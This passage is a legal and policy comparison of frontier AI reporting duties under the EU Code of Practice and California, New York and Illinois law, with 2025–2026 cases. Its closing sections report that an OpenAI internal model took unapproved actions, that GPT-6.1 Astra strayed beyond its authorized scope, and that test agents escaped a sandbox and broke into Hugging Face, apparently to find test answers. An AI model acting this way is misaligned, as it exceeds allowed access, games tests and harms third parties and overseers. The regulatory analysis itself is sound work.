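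The provider must also state in its justification the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For example, it might argue that the risk is acceptable as long as users can't fine-tune the model. If it later offers fine-tuning, that reasoning no longer holds, which is a reason to update the report. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

Samwald and colleagues also want the AI Office to learn about developments that could change risks more broadly. Their examples include a new architecture that needs much less computing power and a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. A company would normally treat such an architecture as a trade secret, and a public report would be a poor place for it.

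Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail where their size and capacity require it. A provider can write a single report for several models if it cannot explain its risk management for one without referring to the others.

### Redactions, omissions and the public summary

Under SB 53, a developer can redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

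These rules are less protective than they look, because the statute requires only summaries. Suppose a model does alarmingly well on one of ten biological weapons tests. The developer must disclose the redaction if it writes a paragraph about that test and blacks it out, but if it describes all ten results in one general sentence, it has arguably redacted nothing. The main limit on such a sentence is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

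In the EU, providers give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. They therefore may not withhold trade secrets, which EU law requires the AI Office to keep confidential.

Providers need to give the public only a summary of the Model Report, and only "[i]f and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary contains high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, and the provider can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's Code of Practice sets no deadline for publication and does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the provider initially decides. For a model released in both places, people in the EU may learn more from the document California requires than from anything published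 under EU rules.

### Delivery and delay

Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They can deliver most of it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for accepting the risks and the information on wider changes in the risk landscape.

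The AI Office may therefore receive a developer's argument for releasing a model about three weeks before the test results that support it. The delay helps developers whose tests finish just before launch, but by the time the AI Office can check the results, the model may have millions of users, and any weights the developer has released cannot be recalled.

A provider also needs a safety and security framework, the Code's counterpart to California's frontier AI framework. The provider must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before launch. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

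### Updating the Model Report

A provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification for accepting the model's risks. This may be a change in the model, such as further training or access to new tools. It may also be something outside the model, such as a serious incident involving a similar model or a better test that shows the original assessment was wrong.

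If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the new version available. If something else prompts the update, it has "a reasonable amount of time". In both cases, the provider must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update internally.

For its most capable models on the market, a provider also sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources have not changed since the last report, if it will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

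### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The last exception is meant mainly for models that add little risk to what a provider has already assessed. A company might release a cheaper, smaller version of its flagship, for example. The smaller version qualifies with regard to a particular risk if

- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause that kind of harm
- it scores no higher than the flagship on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk
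- the company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk

The company still files a Model Report showing that these conditions hold. But it doesn't need independent external evaluators, and if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, it doesn't need to send updates every six months. It can also skip the public summary.

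The flagship has to qualify as a "safe reference model". Normally this means it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also qualify without that assessment, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This shortcut will become less useful as new models outscore those from 2025. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

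### New York and Illinois

New York requires the same seven items and four summaries as California, with the same redaction rules and the same provision for system cards. The two laws' framework requirements differ slightly, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them, like the transparency report requirements, as identical. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that replaced the original RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of its approach. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California but not New York.

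New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can require further reports or publications without new legislation.

Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The statement is closer to a registration than to a safety report, since it doesn't cover the model's dangers. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes. Operating without one can cost the company $1,000 a day. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a similar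 statement and renew it every year.

Illinois copies California's transparency report requirement and adds that large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act does not define "machine-readable". It lets developers publish the basic items and the risk summaries in a system card, but that provision doesn't mention the format rule. A company that publishes only a PDF therefore takes some risk, and it would be safer to publish a structured data file as well.

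Illinois appears to require transparency reports from 1 January 2027, the Act's general starting date, because the clause on these reports has no date of its own. Large developers must include summaries of assessments made under a frontier AI framework, but Illinois doesn't require such a framework until 2028. This gap probably matters little in practice, because California already requires one.

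### What counts as a release

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. This applies regardless of payment or the number of users, so a public chatbot, paid access for software developers, a free download of the weights and giving the model to a single customer all count.

The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore let outside experts test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities without publishing anything first. Without the exclusion, the law would discourage early testing, because a developer would have to report its risk assessment before outsiders could contribute to it. New York has the same exclusion. Illinois adds "researching" to the permitted purposes, making it clearer that academics can study a model before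 release.

Some cases remain uncertain. A developer might give 10,000 people early access to a "beta" version and ask for their comments. The developer learns something about the model, but users mostly use it for their own work. The word "primary" suggests that asking for feedback isn't enough to turn ordinary use into evaluation. SB 53 also doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether a laboratory that supplies a model to its parent company has deployed it.

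The EU's duties depend on "placing on the market", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as first making a model available on the EU market. This means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before that point, so outside evaluators should be able to test a model before release without triggering these duties, much as under California's exclusion.

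Where a model is launched affects the two reporting requirements differently. If a company launches a model in the United States in March and in Europe in May, California's transparency report is due in March and the EU's Model Report in May. SB 53 does not require a model's customers to be in California, so read literally, a covered developer that launched in Europe first would have to publish a transparency report at that launch.

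### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. It gave the model to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had similar abilities. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Willison wrote that Anthropic had not released the model that day, which is true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the model probably counts as released under SB 53.

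Anthropic has not disclosed whether it trained Mythos Preview with more than 10^26 operations. If it did, the question is whether the exclusion for evaluation applied, because the partners were third parties and received the model for use. Their main purpose was to find flaws in their own and other people's software, not to evaluate the model, although the name "Preview" suggests a trial and Anthropic presumably learned from their experience. The extra word in Illinois's law would make no difference, because it covers research into the frontier model itself, not security research that uses the model as a tool.

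On this reading, a transparency report was due by 7 April. Anthropic met the deadline, as its *System Card* (2026) for the model has that date. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had never before published such a card without making the model commercially available. Anthropic probably had to publish a report of some kind, though it was not required to publish one as extensive as the 244-page card.

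The facts that decide the EU result are less clear. Limiting access to a few partners doesn't by itself keep a model off the market. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on an unofficial website, lists the partners as 12 founding organizations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure, and gives a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If that is correct, Anthropic was supplying the model commercially, even though it wasn't on general sale. In that case, a Model Report was due if Anthropic supplied the model to any partner for use in the EU. Amazon Web Services, one of the partners, has data centres there, but that does not show where its staff used the model.

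According to an unofficial wiki, *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic first used an early version of the model internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. No transparency report was due then because no third party had access.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's staged release of Astra in September counted as deployment when the first organizations in its access programme could use the model, not when it reached ordinary ChatGPT customers. The UK AI Security Institute's tests before launch were evaluation, so they did not trigger a report.

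### Who decides whether an update needs a new report

Developers change their models often, and most changes are too small to justify a new safety report. SB 53 therefore requires one only for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but a large developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

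Two companies can therefore treat the same change differently. One might issue a new report whenever training compute grows by 10%. Another might do so only if the update could cross one of its capability thresholds, a test similar to the "plausible chance" rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If an update used 10% more training compute and made a model better at hacking, but left it below the second company's threshold, only the first company would have to report it.

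The developer's criteria are part of its framework, so it has to follow them and publicly justify any material change. This prevents it from quietly making an exception for a particular launch, but not from choosing lenient criteria from the start.

Smaller frontier developers must also publish a new report after a substantial modification, but they are not required to have a framework, so they don't have to define "substantial modification". They can decide case by case whether a change qualifies.

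The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, notes that Illinois also leaves "substantial" undefined. During 2027, Illinois will require a report, but no one will have to define when it is due. From 2028, large developers there will have to explain their criteria for "substantial" in a framework, as in California.

In the EU the provider also makes the first judgement, but against a standard it didn't write. It must decide whether the change materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Model Report already contains those reasons and their limits, so the AI Office can check the provider's answer against them. The EU standard also covers changes that leave the model itself untouched. If a company lets an existing model use 50 times as much computation on each problem, the weights stay the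 same, and it isn't obvious that the company has modified the model under SB 53. But Samwald and colleagues list such an increase as a possible reason for an update.

### A release from notification to update

Suppose a software company with annual revenue of $2 billion plans its first frontier model. It will train the model in California and New York with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the thresholds in the EU and all three states. It has signed the Code of Practice and will launch the model everywhere on the same day. The table covers the model through 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws will be in force. It leaves out incident reports and reports on internal use, and does not account for public holidays.

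| Date in 2027 | EU | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January: the company books computing power and knows that it will exceed the thresholds | Notification to the Commission by 25 January | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| 1 February: training begins | Nothing new | Frontier AI framework on the company's website | New York: disclosure statement to the state office; framework on the website |
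| 22 February: four weeks after notification on 25 January | Safety and security framework final; access for the AI Office within five business days, by 1 March | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| April and May: outside experts test the model | Their available reports go into the Model Report | No report, because evaluation is not deployment | No report |
| 1 June: launch | Model Report to the AI Office, or an interim report that day and the full one by 22 June | Transparency report on the website | The same report on the website; Illinois: machine-readable summaries, and a disclosure statement to the state agency |
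| 7 September: fine-tuned update with much stronger hacking skills | Updated Model Report finished before release; access for the AI Office within five business days of internal approval | New transparency report by release, if the company's own criteria count the update as substantial | The same duty, but Illinois requires no published criteria until 2028 |

SB 53 has no grace period for new developers. The company becomes a large frontier developer when it starts the training run, so its framework should be ready by then, four months before launch. In the EU, the first deadline falls before training begins.

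At launch, the public can read the summaries on the company's website. The AI Office receives the complete evidence or, if the company uses the permitted delay, the argument for release without most of the evidence.

The EU timetable has a gap, because the company must complete its assessment of the September update before release but can show it to the AI Office afterwards. If the company approves its updated Model Report on 6 September and releases the new version the next day, it can wait until 13 September to give the AI Office access, when customers will have had the stronger model for six days.

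In California, whether a new report is due depends on what the company wrote in its framework in February. If it promised one after any large gain in cyber capability, the report is due by 7 September. If its criteria refer only to the amount of additional training, a short fine-tuning run might not qualify, however dangerous the resulting model. The latest public report would then still be the one from June, which gives results for a weaker model.

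After the September update, the next Model Report is due within six months, by 13 March 2028 if the company used the full five business days. The company can skip that report if the model hasn't changed again. An update that only made the model's answers friendlier normally wouldn't require a new report in any of the four jurisdictions.

### Late and missing documents in 2025

Three releases from 2025 show what the California Legislature could have had in mind when it found that some developers' voluntary reporting fell short.

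Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was an experimental release and that it had tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July without publishing results from dangerous-capability tests, though a safety adviser to the company said at the time that it had run them. xAI published a model card in August.

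SB 53 was not yet in force when these models came out, but the explanations are a useful test of its wording, assuming the models were above the compute threshold.

Google's explanation would probably fail. Members of the public could use the experimental version for their own purposes, and the law makes no exception for releases that a company calls experimental. Google could argue that it wanted feedback, but would have to show that evaluation was the release's primary purpose.

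A large developer must publish summaries of its assessments and their results before or at deployment. Under that rule, an assurance that Grok 4 had been tested would not have been enough, and a report published in August would have been more than a month late.

Only OpenAI's explanation, that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", might still be valid. The phrase would have to mean that training took no more than 10^26 operations, rather than that the model was less capable than the company's best. OpenAI has not published the number of operations used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not check such a claim.

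### Three reports from 2026

The 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.1 all contain much more than SB 53 requires, so it is hard to tell whether the law has changed what companies publish.

For example, the changelog in the Mythos Preview card, dated the day after publication, mentions findings by Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems might have interests of their own. California's SB 53 does not require developers to report on that subject. Anthropic also used the changelog to withdraw a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog whenever a provider updates a Model Report. SB 53 does not require one for transparency reports.

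OpenAI's Astra card easily covers the four summaries with its test scores and its account of the safeguards. It also discloses that the UK AI Security Institute could not finish its tests. If the card had stated only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", readers could have come away with a better impression of the outside testing. The ban on misleading statements may encourage such disclosures, but OpenAI was publishing detailed system cards before the ban existed.

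Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 gives the risk level before and after safeguards, which is more informative than a list of steps taken. Meta announced in April 2026, a few months after SB 53 came into force, that it would publish such findings for its most advanced models. The law may have prompted this decision, but Meta also adopted a new safety framework at the same time, and three European and American rivals had long published similar documents.

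The contents of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports have changed less than the consequences of leaving them out. Both companies had published risk assessments voluntarily, and both can now face a penalty if they release a covered model without one. Google and xAI would be a better test of the law's effect, since in 2025 their documents were late. The law could also make reports shorter over time. A large developer that cut a 244-page card to ten pages would still comply if those pages contained the seven items and the four summaries.

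## Reporting on models used only inside the company

A frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. California, New York and the EU have some rules for this period, but none requires a public report on a model that never leaves the company. Regulators receive confidential summaries at most, and the developer largely decides what the public learns.

### Risks before release

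Companies usually use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives this period as about six months for GPT-4 and three weeks for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is only how long METR had access before launch, so OpenAI may have used the model for longer.

During this time a model may write code, run experiments or generate training data for its successor. This work requires access that no customer gets, such as access to training clusters and safety tests. Some employees also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals. Delaney and colleagues distinguish harm that the model causes on its own initiative from harm caused by an employee who misuses or steals it. Either could lead to a cyberattack, the theft of the weights or the sabotage of AI research.

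Sabotage is especially hard to catch with a report due at release. If a model corrupts its successor's training data in March and the company releases the successor in September, the first public report on the successor comes six months after the damage.

The Hugging Face breach showed that testing has risks too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI later said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training run or test in which a model used tools.

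Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model. They argue that regulators need to see what is happening before then, when the risks are least understood.

### California's confidential summaries

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The law sets no maximum interval. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page provides a secure portal for submitting both these summaries and incident reports.

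An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models. Legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The office must let only staff who need the information see the summaries, which are exempt from the public records law.

California law also gives the office fewer duties and powers over these summaries than over incident reports. The office must review the incident reports that developers submit and publish anonymized information about them every year. It may also pass them to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. None of those provisions mentions the internal-use summaries, and the law does not expressly let the office demand the full assessment behind a summary. A summary could therefore have no further effect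 once the office receives it.

A fixed reporting schedule can also miss a short period of internal use. For Claude Mythos Preview, that period ran from 24 February to 7 April 2026. If Anthropic's summaries had been due on 1 February and 1 May, the first one covering the model could have reached the state more than three weeks after the system card was made public.

The statute does not define "internal use". The term clearly includes employees using a model to write software, but it is less clear whether it includes a training run or a safety test. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that use is narrower than development. On that reading, a developer could omit from its summary the risks of an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. But the instruction to construe the law liberally favours including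 them, since a model that can reach outside systems during a test is as dangerous as one doing office work.

### Whether SB 53 compels an assessment

The law requires a summary of "any assessment", which could mean only the assessments the developer has made, in which case a company that made none would have nothing to summarize. Several commentators assume a stronger duty. Delaney and colleagues write that developers must produce internal-use risk reports, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that a company must periodically send an assessment of the risks.

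The stronger reading needs support from elsewhere in section 22757.12. Under paragraph (a)(10), a large developer's published framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Under paragraph (a)(4), the framework must describe how the developer reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must implement and comply with its framework.

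Suppose a company promises in its framework to assess a new model before more than 100 employees can use it. If the company wants to give more employees access, it must do the assessment first, and a summary is due on the next reporting date. If it skips the assessment, it has violated its own framework, even though it has nothing to summarize.

A company that writes that it assesses internal use "where appropriate", but never does so, would probably not satisfy the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis offers some support for the company's position, because it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess risks. But a framework can hardly describe an approach to assessing a risk if the company never assesses it, and a default schedule of every three months would make little sense if the Legislature had expected no assessments.

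The better reading is that the law indirectly requires a company to do some assessment of internal use but lets it decide when and how thoroughly. The law also does not define "extensively", so a developer could argue that a model used by 20 researchers is not used extensively, even if they run thousands of copies of it.

### EU duties before and after market placement

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory starts working on risk well before it files a Model Report. The table assumes that the Act applies to the model.

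| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Notification to the Commission | Within two weeks of the provider knowing that the model will meet the test, possibly before training |
| Safety and security framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before launch |
| Lighter tests, such as automated evaluations | Throughout development, at points the provider chooses, such as a given amount of training compute |
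| Decision on whether the risks are acceptable | Before proceeding with development or use, as well as before release |
| Security measures and serious incident reports | Throughout the model's life |
| Full risk assessment | At the latest before the model goes on the market |
| Model Report | By market placement, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Post-market monitoring | After market placement |

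The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to stop developing or using a model if its risks are unacceptable, a stronger rule than anything SB 53 contains on internal use. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it normally explains that decision to the AI Office only in the Model Report. The AI Office can ask for documentation of evaluations and safeguards earlier, provided it knows what to ask for.

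The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about months of internal use, but only once the model is on the market, and a model that is never put on the market needs no Model Report.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such a model at all and sets out arguments on both sides. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, which are products built around a model, it also covers "putting into service", a term that includes a company's own use in the Union. The duties on systemic risk, however, apply to providers of models rather than systems.

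Recital 97 of the Act partly closes this gap. If a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot is arguably essential to that product, unlike one that staff use only to plan their meetings.

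The main objections rest on two exclusions. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could claim that a model which only designs experiments falls under Article 2(6), but the claim is weaker if the model also maintains the company's products.

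The case for coverage is therefore strongest for a finished model that does routine work on commercial products, and weakest for an experimental version that is used only in tests. If a company runs the model only in California and never uses it in the Union, it is also hard to say that the company has put a system into service there.

### New York and Illinois

Delaney and colleagues call New York's provisions on internal use "substantially identical" to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York must describe their approach to risks from internal use in a framework and report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's new office also has the power to require further reports, so it could ask for more than a short summary.

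New York's disclosure statement is due before development, so the office will at least know about a large developer in the state that never releases anything. Illinois does not require a written policy covering internal models until its framework duties begin in 2028.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that only its own staff use, and it requires some safeguards before release. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's promise to publish findings applies to "major deployments", and the framework does not clearly include internal use in that phrase.

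Anthropic has promised the public more, since its Risk Reports also cover some of its riskier internal models. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic also carried out a 24-hour review, including a check for sandbagging, before staff began using Mythos Preview. A day is a short time to judge a new model, but the review took place before the model had access to internal systems, when a review could still prevent harm.

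Google DeepMind's framework gives examples of safeguards for high-stakes internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. It also requires safety cases for some large-scale internal deployments, but these go to an internal body, so the public and regulators may not see them.

### OpenAI's paused long-horizon model

In a case from July 2026, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model after it took actions the company had not approved. The model was built for long-horizon tasks, which an AI agent works on for long stretches without a person directing each step. OpenAI disclosed the episode later.

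California's SB 53 did not require a transparency report from OpenAI while only its own staff could use the model, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. If training took more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI's framework should have explained how the company assessed the risks of using the model internally. OpenAI then had to include any resulting assessment in its next confidential summary.

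It is unclear whether the pause made a summary due sooner. SB 53 calls for "written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to the reporting schedule or to the summary itself. An incident report was due only if the behaviour met the definition of a critical safety incident, which in most cases requires actual harm.

The EU did not require a Model Report for a model that was not on the market. If the Act covered the model, OpenAI had to reconsider whether the risks of further use were acceptable, and pausing use was an obvious way to comply. OpenAI did not have to tell the public.

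The public therefore learned about the pause because OpenAI chose to disclose it. If the company had not, the California office might have received a summary, but people outside the office would have had no right to read it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

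A public report is due when a model is launched, so if no customer had received GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI owed no transparency report, however much testing it had done. Cancelling the launch did not by itself stop staff from using the model, and OpenAI still had to include any assessment of internal use in its confidential summaries if the model was above the compute threshold.

A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment for a model it finds safe enough to sell, but not for one it finds too risky to sell but useful in its own research. This is backwards from the public's point of view, because the public is told less about the riskier model. Requiring a report for every cancelled release would be a poor fix, since it would penalize developers for being cautious. It would be better to require a report when internal use becomes extensive, whether or not the developer cancels the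 launch.

Regulators might have learned somewhat more under the EU's rules. The development plans in a Model Report must cover how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. If OpenAI placed the original Astra on the EU market in September and followed the Code, its report should have given the AI Office some idea of what OpenAI expected of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor planned for October. The office would not necessarily have known what the tests later found.

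The public learned from the press that the release had been called off and, in general terms, why. Neither California law nor the Code gave the public a right to see the test results.

### Public disclosure or confidentiality

The security argument for confidentiality is strongest for details of safeguards. A description of how a company watches its employees could help a dishonest employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues therefore want companies to discuss insider threats in a confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving model might read published information about the controls meant to contain it. The California Legislature similarly found that assessments of internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety.

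Trade secrets are a separate concern. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of a model's family or computing budget could reveal a new training run long before launch. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push rivals to do the same.

One argument for publication is that outsiders find problems a company misses. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But Anthropic had given him private access, so the example supports outside inspection more directly than publication. The better argument is that publication creates a record people can use to check a company's later claims. It also lets researchers and legislators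 see how much AI development the models are doing.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general information and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. The public could learn, for example, which kinds of work a model does, how long it runs without human direction and how much of its work people review. Regulators would also see the exact research processes and weaknesses in the safeguards.

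Companies already publish some information about their internal use of models. Anthropic disclosed that staff had widely used Mythos Preview in the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity. Since Anthropic could reveal this about one of its most sensitive models, commercial secrecy does not justify withholding all general information about such use.

Regulators also depend on what companies choose to tell them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the original Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Delaney and colleagues propose to reduce this discretion by requiring a company to send regulators an updated safety argument within 14 days if a new internal model or a serious incident undermined the old one. This deadline would fit the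 pace of internal development better than a quarterly summary.

California could keep the summaries confidential and still inform the public by adding aggregated information about internal use to its yearly incident report. But there are so few large frontier developers that readers might easily guess which company an anonymous entry described. The office would have to keep the entries general, or the Legislature would have to accept that readers could identify the companies.

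## When an incident must be reported

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report an AI incident mainly when it has killed or injured someone. The EU's Code of Practice also covers serious cyberattacks and thefts of model weights, even when nobody is hurt. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold.

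### Definitions and deadlines

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The laws differ in how quickly a developer must report such an incident.

| Law | Reportable events | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Access to, changes to or theft of model weights, without authorization, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
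| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours in imminent danger | State agency |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents in which the model was directly or indirectly involved | 2 to 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

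The AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets a deadline for each type of harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
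| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is shorter than for a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading when the provider learns of it. The deadline applies even if the provider only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible.

In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Under the Code, it starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be much later than the incident. A company that reads about a cyberattack in the news, without knowing that its own model carried it out, does not yet have to report it. This is reasonable because the company cannot report what it does not know, but it gives developers with poor monitoring more time than those that watch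 their models closely.

### What a report contains

California law requires little detail in an incident report. The state's form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review their reports.

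Under the Code, the initial report must cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and describe any related patterns the provider has found, such as a series of near misses.

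Neither set of rules gives the public a right to read the reports. California's yearly summaries, which leave out company names, are due starting 1 January 2027. People outside government therefore usually learn about an incident from the developer, the victim or a journalist.

### Theft, loss of control and deception in the state laws

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a frontier model, the Code gives the developer five days to report the theft. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If the thieves use the model in an attack that injures someone seven months later, the theft becomes reportable, but the state will have lost seven months in which it could have prepared.

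SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" slightly more widely. There, the theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not oblige the company to report.

Loss of control of a model also counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" to life. If a model is out of control and about to hurt someone for the first time, there may be no critical safety incident yet, so the rule may not apply until after the first injury.

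Harm from a catastrophic risk is an even harder test to meet, because it requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm. It has four conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
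- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that lies to a customer does not meet these conditions. Neither does one that hides its reasoning during a test for that behavior, even if the result alarms its developer.

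### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to an isolated environment. The test used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable unreleased model. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers.

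Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests. It stopped the intrusion, told law enforcement, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. At the time, it did not know whose agent it was (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

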